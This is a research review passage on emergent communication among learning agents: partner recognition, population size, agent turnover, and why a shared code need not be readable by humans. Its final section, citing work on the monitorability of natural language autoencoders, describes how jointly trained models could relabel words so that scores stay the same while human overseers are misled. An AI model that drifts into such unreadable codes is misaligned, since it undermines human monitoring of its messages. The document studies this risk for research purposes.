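Partitioning can be partial. In fully connected groups of ten pairs, Michel and colleagues gave ordinary mixed training a weight of α in each receiver's learning and gave the receiver's own sender the remaining 1 − α. All the groups scored above 99%, so the researchers compared the structure of their languages using topographic similarity. This measure is high when similar objects receive similar messages, and it resembles the structure score in Raviv and colleagues' experiment with people. Topographic similarity dropped at α = 0.1, the smallest amount of mixing they tried, and kept falling as α rose to 1.

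The cat-and-dog example suggests why a little mixing matters. With two agents and α = 0.1, A's receiver takes 95% of its training from A and 5% from B. If B uses word 3 for a cat, the receiver rarely hears the word, but the answer is a cat whenever it does, so the best interpretation is still "cat" with certainty. Less exposure to another sender slows the learning of its code but does not change the best interpretation. This experiment did not measure understanding between strangers because a fully connected group has no strangers.

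A small amount of training with other partners also has a large effect. Michel and colleagues kept the receivers partitioned and varied how often senders played with other agents' receivers, using a weight β that ranged from 0 (ten isolated pairs) to 0.5 (normal partitioned training). Topographic similarity, on a 100-point scale, was 25.6 for the isolated pairs, 33.3 at β = 0.01 and 38.1 at β = 0.5. Their explanation is that agents first master communication with their own receivers, and once they have little left to gain there, even a lightly weighted reward for being understood by others dominates the learning.

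### Agents that both speak and listen

Partitioning makes each sender–receiver pair more like a person, who has to both speak and listen. Training agents in both roles can have a similar effect, depending on who talks to whom and how many signals are available.

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained agents to both speak and listen. When only two agents trained together, they understood each other well, but when either played with a copy of itself, success dropped to 10%, the level of chance. Each had its own way of speaking, which only the other had learned to interpret. When more than two agents trained together, each did as well with a copy of itself as with the others.

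A smaller game helps show why three agents can succeed where two fail. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) gave the sender a state to report, such as a red or a green light, and the receiver a choice of two actions. Neither could see the other's side, and both received the same reward. Two agents learned to coordinate perfectly in all 1,000 runs, but in about half of their interactions, the sender would have responded to the same signal with a different action from the receiver's. When a third agent joined, these populations recovered only 80% of the maximum reward on average. Groups that began with three agents, all interacting with one another, reached 99% of the maximum, and the sender would have taken the same action as the receiver 98% of the time.

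These agents ended up with about two signals for two states, so any disagreement between senders produced a collision. With three agents, A, B and C, C has to understand both A and B, so those two must signal alike. A and C must also signal alike, because B has to understand them both. All three therefore use the same signals, and an agent that understands the others also understands itself. With only two agents, nothing connects the way A signals with the way A interprets B. Having more than two agents is not enough by itself, because the misunderstandings returned when Kondylidis and colleagues prevented two of the three from interacting. The same happened with four agents in two groups that talked only to each other.

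The argument also depends on the shortage of signals. With words to spare, C could understand A and B without their agreeing on anything.

Some researchers have agents practise with copies of themselves. The agents in *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had to find and pick up items together, sending one of four symbols at each step. Trained pairs succeeded more than 95% of the time, but each agent failed when paired with its own copy. Adding games with their own copies encouraged agents to use messages that they could also understand. *NeLLCom-X* (2024) found that agents needed self-play to keep understanding their own messages as their language changed in a group, even though their speaking and listening networks shared some parameters.

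Self-play alone did not prevent private codes in Michel and colleagues' ring. Under ordinary training, each sender already played with its own receiver and its neighbours' receivers, and each receiver learned all three codes. Partitioning worked by removing the neighbours' messages from the receiver's training.

Toquebiau and colleagues' agents used the same parameters for speaking and listening, and their populations agreed on words far more than populations with separate roles did. The shared parameters may not fully explain the difference, because the listeners also learned to reproduce the word they had just heard, which directly encourages conformity. A language model also reads and writes with the same parameters, so in this respect it is more like these agents than like Michel and colleagues' separate senders and receivers.

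### Recognising the partner

All of this assumes that agents don't know whom they are talking to. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the hidden assumptions of standard population training. If a receiver knows that sender *i* is speaking, it can use the posterior for that sender's code alone, so collisions do no harm. For example, if B reverses A's words, the receiver takes word 1 to mean a cat when A says it and a dog when B says it, and accuracy returns from 50% to 100%.

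In *Emergence of Multilingualism in Population based Referential Games* (2020), Verma trained separate communities of speakers and listeners to name five kinds of image with five words. One travelling speaker played in every community and received a label for the community it was in. With two communities, the divergence between its languages in different communities was 4.74, compared with 0.24 within the same community. The speaker had learned a different code for each community, and because it had no spare words, only the label kept the codes apart. Verma describes the results of this small experiment as preliminary.

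Agarwal and colleagues' agents had no such label, but in a conversation of several turns, the earlier turns can serve as one. If *h* is the conversation so far, the best interpretation of the next message weights each partner's code by how likely that partner now is:

ρ*(x | m, h) is proportional to p(x) × Σ p(i | h) πᵢ(m | x), with the sum running over the partners *i*.

If each turn is about a new object and two partners use the same words with reversed meanings, the agent is right 50% of the time at first and 90% of the time once it is 90% sure which partner it has. If it becomes certain after two turns, it gets half of those two right and all of the later ones, which averages 90% over a ten-turn conversation and 99% over 100 turns. Longer conversations therefore reduce the average accuracy the agent loses by keeping a private code for each partner, so random pairing does less to discourage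 such codes.

Applying this to dialogue agents is an inference, not an experimental result. It depends on agents recognising partners from their behaviour and adjusting to them, both of which experiments have found in other games.

The closest match is *ConventionPlay*, by Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in which two agents had to choose matching actions in each of 20 trials. Agents with memory were trained with a population of partners, each committed to a particular action. Most of the training methods tested produced agents that matched a new partner's convention within one to three steps. When all conventions gave equal rewards, agents trained by several of the methods earned about 95% of the normalised reward, roughly what they would earn if they failed to match in one trial out of 20. Because adapting to each partner loses so little reward, an agent has little reason to push every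 partner towards the same convention.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, examined the memory of agents that cooked soup with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve. The reward did not include the partner's speed, yet a simple statistical model could predict that speed from the agent's memory, with accuracy rising as the episode went on. The information was clearest in agents that had trained with many partners and could decide which task the partner did, and much weaker in agents that could not influence the partner's task. Agents seem to keep track of a partner when doing so earns reward, as it would if partners used different codes.

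Agents can also learn to recognize their partners when their interests conflict. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. An agent trained against many fixed strategies, without labels identifying them, inferred which kind of opponent it faced and adapted to it within a single 100-round game.

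Evidence from language models is less clear. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to say which of five model families had written a text. They report that models recognise their own family best, but this may partly reflect a habit of guessing their own family. On mathematical texts, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognising GPT models. F1 combines the share of a family's texts that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that family. A model that answered "GPT" every time would score about 0.36, assuming the nine models tested supplied equal numbers of texts.

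In another comparison, Claude models scored 0.42 for their own family and 0.41 for GPT, which they could not have done by always giving the same answer. In conversations of one to three turns, most models got better at identifying their partner as the conversation went on, though GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. None of these models had been trained for the task. An agent in a population has an easier task because it only needs to recognize its partner's habits, not name the partner, and it earns reward for recognizing them.

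People keep partner-specific conventions too. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes experiments in which two people who repeatedly refer to the same objects develop a shorthand, but don't necessarily use it with someone new. The shorthand does no damage because they can still use the common language with strangers. An agent that has drifted from English with every partner may have no common language to fall back on.

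Partitioned training would also be undermined if senders could recognise receivers. The two parts of a sender's objective conflict only because the sender uses one code for everyone. A sender that recognises receiver *j* can use *j*'s code with *j* and keep its own code for its own receiver. It earns the full reward on both parts without the codes merging, much like Verma's travelling speaker.

To test directly whether an agent uses one code with everyone or several, researchers could replace its partner partway through a conversation without warning, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did in their cooking game. The change should make little difference to an agent with one code, but the performance of an agent with several should drop and then recover as it recognises the new partner. Replacing partners during training might also discourage private codes, because the agent could no longer rely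 on the opening turns to tell who is speaking later.

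## Population size, contact between groups and replacement of partners

Training an agent with a population involves choosing how many partners to include, which of them talk to each other and whether to replace them along the way. In most experiments, adding partners made little difference by itself. The pattern of contact and the timing of replacements mattered more. The agents in these experiments started without any human language, so the results show how well agents agree with one another and how easily newcomers learn their code, but not whether people could read it.

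### Larger populations

Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, compared populations of 2, 6 and 10 agents, half senders and half receivers. After training, Fitzgerald paired a sender and a receiver from different populations of the same size, keeping the parts of their networks that processed images but resetting the parts that handled language to random values. The two agents then learned to communicate about new pictures. Agents from the larger populations learned faster and became more accurate than agents from isolated pairs, but populations of 6 did better than populations of 10.

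Each result averages only four pairs, and the test mainly measures how the agents had learned to see. The share of receivers a sender could meet also changed with population size. Every agent had four training spells, so a sender in the population of 6 could meet all three receivers, while a sender in the population of 10 could meet at most four of the five.

In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita and colleagues found no benefit from larger populations when all agents learned at the same speed. They measured how similar the senders' messages were, how consistently each sender described an object, how structured the language was and how well the agents handled new objects. None of the four improved with population size, and their correlations with it ranged from −0.14 to −0.52.

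The objects in that study were simple lists of attributes. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) used photographs and made receivers choose from 1,024 candidates. Training ten pairs takes about ten times as much compute as training one, so they also compared the populations with the best of ten separately trained pairs. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

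| Training | Celebrity faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.00% | 96.09% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.73% | 97.55% |
| Population of 10 pairs | 91.06% | 95.78% |
| Population of 50 pairs | 90.69% | 95.29% |
| Population of 10 pairs, with imitation | 91.84% | 96.79% |
| Population of 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.82% | 96.70% |

Increasing the population from 10 pairs to 50 lowered accuracy slightly on both sets of photographs. However, the population scores average over many combinations of sender and receiver, whereas the agents in a single pair only had to understand each other. The populations therefore learned to talk to many partners with little or no loss of accuracy.

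Chaabouni and colleagues also trained new receivers on the finished codes. With the faces, codes from populations were easier to learn than codes from single pairs, but on one of the tasks the code from 10 pairs was easier than the code from 50. The ImageNet results showed no such benefit.

Imitation helped more reliably. The program periodically picked a random group of senders and trained them all to reproduce the messages of the most successful one. This directly rewards agreement between senders, which random pairing doesn't do when receivers can learn several codes at once.

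### Unequal learning speeds

These results seem to conflict with Raviv and colleagues' experiment, in which larger groups of people created more structured languages. Rita and colleagues suspected that the artificial agents were too alike, since people differ in how fast they learn. They tested this by giving each agent its own probability of updating after a game.

The first experiments used two senders and two receivers. When the senders learned quickly and the receivers slowly, the senders used almost the same messages, and the language was more structured and consistent. Reversing the speeds made the messages less similar and the language less structured and consistent. A fast receiver soon learns whatever messages a sender uses, so almost any code works. A slow receiver changes little, so the sender has to find messages that the receiver already interprets well. Two senders with the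 same slow receiver are likely to find the same messages.

The researchers then drew every agent's speed at random from a wide distribution. As the population grew from 2 to 20, agreement between senders rose from low to nearly perfect, and the structure score rose by 22% on average. Rita and colleagues suggest that a larger population is more likely to contain a few very slow receivers, which force the senders to adapt. But the largest mixed populations did no better than the best group with two senders and well-chosen speeds. A developer could therefore get the same benefit by slowing a few receivers instead of enlarging the population.

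This strengthens the earlier doubt about Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, that the lone agent may have kept its English because its partners changed slowly. Rita and colleagues suspect that unequal numbers of senders and receivers affect language partly by changing how fast the two learn relative to each other.

### Populations of up to a thousand

The largest populations discussed so far had 100 agents, 50 on each side. Toquebiau and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. In each game, the speaker used a single word to pick out one of two photographs. The researchers trained every population until its agents had played an average of 100,000 games each.

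They measured agreement with a score called conventionality, which is the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same word for the same target in the same scene. If *N* agents describe a scene and *u* of them use a particular word, then

conventionality = Σ u(u − 1) / [N(N − 1)], with the sum running over the words used.

If nine of ten agents say one word and the tenth says another, the score is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 80%. With a split of eight to two, it is 64%. The reported figures are averages over 1,000 scenes and ten training runs.

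| Agents | Games in total | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 98.97% | 91.23% |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.40% | 91.62% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.89% | 92.01% |

Agreement hardly changed as the population grew, and success fell by only three points. That drop may be temporary, because a successful word takes longer to spread through a larger population. The training curves suggest that populations of all three sizes eventually reach about the same level.

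This model differs from most earlier ones in three ways. Its agents speak and listen with the same parameters, its listeners learn to reproduce the words they hear (see the previous section), and its agents learn after every game and then change partners. Most earlier experiments kept two agents together for a whole batch of games. In a test with 100 agents and photographs of faces, batches of 10, 100 and 500 games lowered both success and agreement, and larger batches lowered them more. Success also fell when agents learned after every game but kept the same partner for longer. Changing partners often therefore seems to help, separately from the number of partners available.

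Another of their experiments supports the earlier argument about spare words. When half the agents could only speak and the other half could only listen, conventionality was 80.5% with a vocabulary of 10 words but 6.1% with 500. Agents that could do both settled on 31 to 35 commonly used words whenever they had at least 35 available, and their conventionality stayed above 81%.

The result for a thousand agents is limited because the task needed very few words. In a separate run with ten agents and the same photographs, about four words made up 95% of everything said. With faces and ten candidates per game, ten agents used about 36 words and agreed 83% of the time. Toquebiau and colleagues have shown that a small convention can spread through a very large group, but a dialogue agent needs sentences and a far larger vocabulary.

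### From two agents to three

Going from two agents to three can matter more than adding a thousand after that. In the experiment by Kondylidis and colleagues, two agents coordinated perfectly even though they interpreted the signal differently about half the time. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the receiver should open a switch when a light is red and close it when the light is green. The sender sees only the light, the receiver controls the switch, and the agents take turns in the two roles.

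| Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | Response to x | Response to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | closes | opens |
| B | y | x | opens | closes |

Every exchange between A and B succeeds. When A sees red it sends x, and B opens the switch. When B sees red it sends y, and A opens the switch. But A would have closed the switch if it had received x. Neither agent can detect the mismatch, because the sender sees the reward but not the receiver's action. In about 40% of the 1,000 runs, the agents almost always shared meanings by the end, and in another 40% they almost never did.

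The mismatch causes failures when a third agent, C, joins. A sends x for red and B sends x for green, so C must misunderstand one of them. When C sends x, either A or B will misunderstand, because they respond to x in opposite ways. Whatever C does, on average only four of the six sender-receiver pairs can succeed.

A population in this position averages 0.33 when a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. If half the original pairs had reversed meanings and half had shared ones, the average over all runs would be about 0.67, but the actual average was 0.80. The populations probably did better by using extra signals, since their agents had learned 2.75 on average when two would have been enough.

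Starting with three agents avoids the problem only if they all interact. While two of the three could not play together, the populations still earned an average of 0.99. Once Kondylidis and colleagues let those two play together, the average dropped to 0.69, and after 10,000 more games it had recovered only to 0.71. With four agents in two groups, agents in the same group came to use signals similarly, with an alignment score of 0.86, but the whole population scored only 0.64.

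Training assistants with simulated users usually has this two-group structure, because assistants don't talk to other assistants and simulators don't talk to other simulators. Adding more agents to both groups would not create conversations within either group. Kondylidis and colleagues recommend including at least three agents that all play with one another in every situation. If all three succeed, they must share meanings, and any other agent that succeeds with one of them presumably does too. Like the earlier argument about three agents, this holds only when signals are scarce, and the experiments used at most three states and three actions. Language models have far more signals available, so success among three of them would be weaker evidence of shared meaning.

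### When two groups meet

Graesser and colleagues, in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, studied what happens when groups with established codes come into contact. Each agent in a pair saw a random half of a picture of a coloured shape. After exchanging messages, both had to choose the right caption from ten.

The researchers trained two groups of ten agents separately, then let some agents, called bridge agents, play with members of the other group. The bridge agents were the first to learn to communicate with the other group, but the rest soon caught up without ever meeting anyone from it. A new convention can therefore reach agents indirectly, through partners who have already adopted it.

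This worked better when the groups had more contact. After 200,000 games, agents that had never played together succeeded 65.6% of the time when games between groups were twice as common as games within them, and 52.4% of the time when they were half as common. The researchers also varied the chance that any two agents from different groups were allowed to play together. The middle column below is a calculation that assumes groups of ten and independent links.

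| Chance of a link between two agents | Expected share of bridge agents | Success between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 65% | 42.1% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 51.1% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | almost 100% | 66.3% |

Graesser and colleagues interpret the levelling-off at about 0.20 as a critical amount of contact. But at that point, about nine agents in ten would be bridge agents, so the experiment doesn't show that a few bridge agents can unite two large groups.

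Graesser and colleagues kept one group at ten agents and varied the other from three to ten to find out which code survived. They then had agents that still used an original code play with agents from the merged population. When the groups differed clearly in size, the merged population adopted the larger group's code. That group's original speakers could communicate almost perfectly with the merged population, while the smaller group's did little better than chance. When the groups were almost equal, speakers of both original codes did clearly better than chance, so the merged population had developed a mixed language. Its agents also varied their messages less than before, which the researchers compare with the simplification that linguists find in creole languages.

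Agents in this game are rewarded for being understood, whichever code they use. If a few English-speaking agents joined a larger group with a private code, they would probably abandon English unless something else kept them using it. Adding a minority of English-speaking partners may therefore be a poor remedy for private language if those partners can also learn.

Longer chains of groups produced dialects. Graesser and colleagues connected five groups of five agents in a line, so each group had contact only with its neighbours. Agents understood neighbouring groups almost as well as their own, but success fell with distance, and the groups at the two ends could not communicate at all. Doubling the size of the middle group brought the three central groups closer together, but the more distant groups understood each other less. When every group had contact with every other, the differences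 between neighbours and distant groups disappeared.

Testing agents only with their training partners would not have revealed the problem, as was also true of Michel and colleagues' ring of agents. A developer who divides partners into specialised pools, for example by task or language, should therefore also test agents with partners from pools they never met in training.

### Replacing partners with beginners

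A partner can also be new because it has just replaced an old one. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) asked whether a sender that has to teach its code repeatedly will develop one that is easier to learn.

The researchers used 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, and two-letter messages. They wrote a regular language, in which one letter always gave the colour and the other the shape, then shuffled its messages among the objects to make irregular languages. New receivers learned the regular language much faster, since knowing the letter for "red" helps with every red object.

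In the main experiment, one sender trained with 50 receivers in succession. After every 6,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the receiver with an untrained one. Another sender kept the same receiver for all 300,000 steps. Both senders reached about 97% success. With replacement, the language became easier for new receivers to learn, and its topographic similarity, the measure of structure introduced earlier, rose to 0.59. Without replacement, the language became harder to learn, and the score fell to 0.51.

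In one of the most regular languages that emerged when partners were replaced, "bg" meant a black square, "bd" a black star and "hg" a blue square. Someone who knew these three messages could guess that "hd" meant a blue star. Most of the languages were far less regular.

Li and Bowling attribute the improvement to changes in the sender's messages when a new receiver arrives. Their training method gives the sender a small bonus for varying its messages, but the reward for success outweighs this bonus while the receiver understands nearly everything. A new receiver can only guess, so success drops to 20% and the sender gets less reward for repeating its old messages. It starts to vary them, and the ones that the new receiver learns fastest are the first to earn rewards again. Consistent with this explanation, the variety of the sender's messages jumped whenever a new receiver arrived. When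 the researchers halved the bonus, replacement no longer had a noticeable effect.

A population with a steady flow of newcomers might seem even better, since the sender would always have both beginners and experienced receivers to satisfy. The results went the other way:

| Receivers | Replacement | Success just after a replacement | Final structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 6,000 steps | 20% | 0.59 |
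| 2 | one at a time | about 55% | 0.57 |
| 10 | one at a time | about 82% | about 0.56 |

When a beginner replaced one of ten receivers, the other nine still understood the old code, so there was little pressure on the sender to change it. When Li and Bowling replaced all ten at once, the score returned to 0.59. A large population can therefore weaken the pressure to improve an awkward convention.

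Gradual replacement did help in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained five questioners and five answerers. The answerer saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and the questioner had to find out two of these attributes by exchanging single symbols with the answerer over two rounds. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced one questioner and one answerer with untrained agents.

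The researchers tested the agents on combinations of attributes that never appeared in training, such as green and dotted. Replacement raised accuracy on these from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Populations with replacement did better than populations that trained for just as long without it. It made little difference whether they replaced the oldest agents, the least successful ones or random ones.

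The newcomers seem to have learned the existing language instead of inventing their own. In one population, a recently added answerer used almost the same symbols as an older one and caused the same mistakes with green circles, purple circles and red triangles. Two agents are unlikely to develop the same mistakes independently.

The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different games and measures. One possible reason for the different results is that Cogswell and colleagues replaced agents on both sides. A new questioner or answerer has to learn the code to speak as well as to listen, so the parts that are hard to learn have more chances to disappear. Li and Bowling never replaced their sender, so it could keep its habits as long as most receivers understood them.

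Agreement also makes a code easier for newcomers to learn. Toquebiau and colleagues added an untrained listener to populations of 100 agents that had all reached 95% success. The newcomer needed about 10,000 games to reach the same level when the agents had not learned to imitate each other, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest. Populations that imitated more agreed on more of their words, so the newcomer had fewer synonyms to learn.

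An easily learned code may still be far from English, and beginners could harm an agent that already speaks English, because an untrained receiver understands English no better than any other code. In Li and Bowling's account, the arrival of such a receiver encourages the sender to try something different, which for this agent would mean moving away from English. Resetting partners to human-trained weights, discussed later, avoids this problem.

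### How turnover causes drift

Newcomers that learn from experienced agents may still not copy the language exactly. In *Emergent Communication in Aging Populations*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Dziewoński (2025) tested how well agents from different generations understood each other. Communication between generations got worse at every replacement rate and population size tried, but it lasted longer when replacement was slower and, perhaps surprisingly, when the population was smaller.

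The process resembles Graesser and colleagues' chain of dialects, but spread over time. Each generation can understand the one it learned from, but small changes accumulate until distant generations cannot understand each other. Current agents could still communicate well with one another, so to detect the problem a developer would have to save old agents and test them with new ones, much as Graesser and colleagues did with the original codes of their merged groups.

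Dziewoński reduced the drift by making agents learn quickly when young and slowly when old. Populations in which all agents learned slowly could not absorb newcomers before the next replacement, and those in which all agents learned quickly changed their language too fast to form stable conventions. Mixed populations did substantially better than either because older agents kept the language steady while younger ones learned it.

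Slow learners also had a stabilising effect in Rita and colleagues' experiments, where slow receivers led fast senders to agree. In Dziewoński's populations, however, even the slow learners eventually leave, and their replacements learn only from other agents. Once a change has spread through the whole population, no agent retains the earlier usage.

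## Why a shared language need not be a human one

Contact between groups, imitation and steady replacement of agents can all lead a population to a common code, but none of them determines which code that will be. If all the agents swap the same words, they lose no reward, however many partners each has, so a population can agree perfectly on a language that no person can read.

### Swapping every word at once

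Imagine a population that already speaks perfect English. Every sender now replaces its words according to one fixed list, and every receiver uses the same list to translate back before it responds. Four premises lead to the conclusion that no agent's reward changes:

1. The reward depends on what the receiver does, and words affect it only through the receiver's response.
2. The list is one-to-one, so any two messages that differed before still differ.
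3. Every sender applies the list and every receiver undoes it.
4. The population's objective is a weighted sum of the rewards of its pairs.

Write s(m) for the message that replaces *m*. The altered sender *i* produces s(m) exactly as often as it used to produce *m*, and the altered receiver *j* responds to s(m) exactly as it used to respond to *m*:

π′ᵢ(s(m) | x) = πᵢ(m | x) and ρ′ⱼ(x | s(m)) = ρⱼ(x | m).

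Every exchange then has the same outcome with the same probability as before, so U′(i, j) = U(i, j) for every pair. If wᵢⱼ is how often sender *i* meets receiver *j*, the objective of the whole population is

Σ wᵢⱼ U(i, j), with the sum running over all pairs,

and it cannot change if none of its terms does. The weights could describe a single pair, a ring of 20 pairs or a thousand agents that all meet one another.

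The same reasoning applies to most of the methods described so far. Partitioned training penalises differences between the agents' codes, but those differences stay the same if all the codes change together. Imitation rewards a sender for copying another sender, whatever words that sender uses. An untrained newcomer that treats all words alike would learn the swapped language as quickly as the original.

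*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this for two language models trained together. The first model writes an English explanation of a third model's activations, the numbers that model computes while it processes text. The second model tries to reconstruct those numbers from the explanation. If the first model changes its wording consistently and the second undoes the change, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the explanation at face value reads different claims. What the person learns depends on whether the first model uses words the way the person understands them, and no reconstruction score can measure that.

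These languages earn equal rewards, but they are equally likely only if the agents' starting weights and learning procedure also treat all words alike. With 20 objects and 20 words, English is then one of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equally likely codes, compared with six for the ball, the cup and the key. Otherwise, some codes are more likely than others, though not necessarily the human ones.

Many experiments give agents no reason to prefer a human language. Peters (2025) points out in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* that research in this field concentrates on simple, artificial tasks that agents can generally solve without a human language. Researchers also lack common measures of how humanlike a language is, so their results are hard to compare.

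### What can favour human language

English has a large advantage at first if agents start with weights learned from human text, because several agents would have to change together to adopt another code, as with Agarwal and colleagues' copies. But small changes that partners can follow barely lower the reward, and the reward gives agents no incentive to return to English afterwards. For example, Lee and colleagues' translators began with good English and lost much of it.

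The third premise fails when some partners keep to human usage, because those partners do not undo the swap. Suppose one partner in ten always interprets messages as English, and a private code fails completely with that partner. An agent that uses the private code with everyone can score at most 90%, while an agent that uses English could still score 100%. The penalty disappears if the agent can recognise the English-reading partner and switch to English.

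Penalizing agents for each letter they send rules out some alternatives to English. If they mention cats more often than hippopotamuses, swapping the words "cat" and "hippopotamus" increases the total penalty. Swapping "cat" and "dog" still leaves it unchanged, however, and the code with the lowest penalty would give the shortest strings to the most common meanings, which English does only roughly. The penalty therefore favours brevity, whether or not people can read the result.

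The learner's biases matter too, since some codes may be easier for a neural network to learn or more natural for it to produce. These biases help people only if they resemble human biases.

The agents may also divide up the world differently from people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that joint training could shape the distinctions agents make as well as the words they use for them. A simple dictionary could then fail to translate their language, because some of their words would have no human equivalent. This hypothesis goes further than the relabelling argument, which needs only a change of words.

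### Arbitrary conventions in large populations

In simple models, random mixing leads a population to agree on a code even when nothing favours one code over another. A signalling game with two states, two signals and two actions, like the one with the light and the switch, has two perfect systems, each the reverse of the other. According to Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, large, randomly mixing populations in traditional evolutionary models always end up with one of them.

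Fulker and colleagues instead let agents choose their own partners, and agreement broke down. In 87% of 1,000 simulations, some agents formed groups in which two types sent and interpreted signals in opposite ways, like the mismatched pair in Kondylidis and colleagues' game. These groups communicated well because each type sought out the other. An outsider who saw only the signals could not tell which state the sender had seen, because the two types used each signal for opposite states.

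Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated 100,000 agents choosing between two words for one object. Each use of a word added 1 to its weight for both speaker and hearer, and agents chose words with probability proportional to the square of the weight. When everyone could meet everyone, almost the whole population settled on one word. On a grid, where agents met only their neighbours, the population split into lasting patches that used different words. When the probability was proportional to the weight itself, neither word dominated, even when everyone could meet everyone. Wide contact therefore led to a shared word only when agents strongly favoured words that had already been used often.

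Language models also settle on arbitrary conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game in randomly drawn pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 if not. The points appeared only in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. An agent could see its last five games, and the prompt did not mention a larger group.

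Populations of all four models tested (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) agreed on a single letter. All but the oldest Llama did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many games as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed.

The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first game. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents reacted to their early results, using a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game. After an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would have been equal if the model had treated the letters alike, so it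 was biased towards M, a letter with no special meaning for people.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. They also argue that agents that keep using the last word that worked will agree almost automatically. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that a model cannot work out which letter to choose just from knowing the game. Every model they questioned also assumed that it faced a single opponent. Repeating the first successful choice works well with one opponent, but if every agent in a population did so rigidly, different pairs would get stuck on different letters.

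The dispute is about whether the models invented the practice of agreeing. It matters less here, because a model whose training data covered naming games thoroughly could still settle on any letter. Agreement also doesn't depend on the points. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 copies of GPT-4o played a version of the game with three labels and no explicit reward, and their choices still converged on one label.

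Once a population had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. When there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. In Graesser and colleagues' study, the smaller group gave up its language. Flint Ashery and colleagues' result is more encouraging because their added agents never switched. A few partners that always use English might therefore protect it in some populations, but developers would have to find the necessary share by experiment because it varies so widely.

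### Drift that partners have in common

Dialogue agents differ from these players because they start with a human language and can lose it. How far extra partners slow this loss depends on whether the partners drift in the same direction. Suppose a number measures how far a partner's use of some expression has moved from human usage, and split it into two parts:

drift of partner *i* = common part + individual part of *i*.

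The common part is the same for every partner in the population. The individual parts vary independently and are zero on average. An agent that has to suit all its partners will tend towards their average usage, in which the individual parts partly cancel. With *n* partners,

variance of the average drift = common variance + individual variance / *n*.

If the common variance is 0.2 and the individual variance is 0.8, three partners leave a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47. The right-hand column gives the results when more of the drift is common.

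| Partners | Common 0.2, individual 0.8 | Common 0.6, individual 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.60 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They show that going from one partner to three can help a great deal, as it seemed to in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but no number of partners reduces the drift below the part common to all of them.

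A common reward increases the drift that partners share because it rewards them all for the same shortcuts. If the task does not require articles or polite phrases, for example, all the partners may drop them. A common base model also increases shared drift, since copies of one model start with the same quirks and are likely to make the same choice between equally good alternatives. Partners that train with the same agent also learn its habits, so one agent's drift can spread to the others.

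In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for the role of the base model. They asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language for a set of ten made-up flags and to describe one of them in a single word. Another copy of GPT-4o, which had not seen the vocabulary, picked the right flag 71% of the time. Qwen2-VL and Llama 4 Maverick scored 48% and 47%. With plain English, these two models were only about five points behind GPT-4o on average, so general ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-4o had apparently invented words that another copy could easily interpret.

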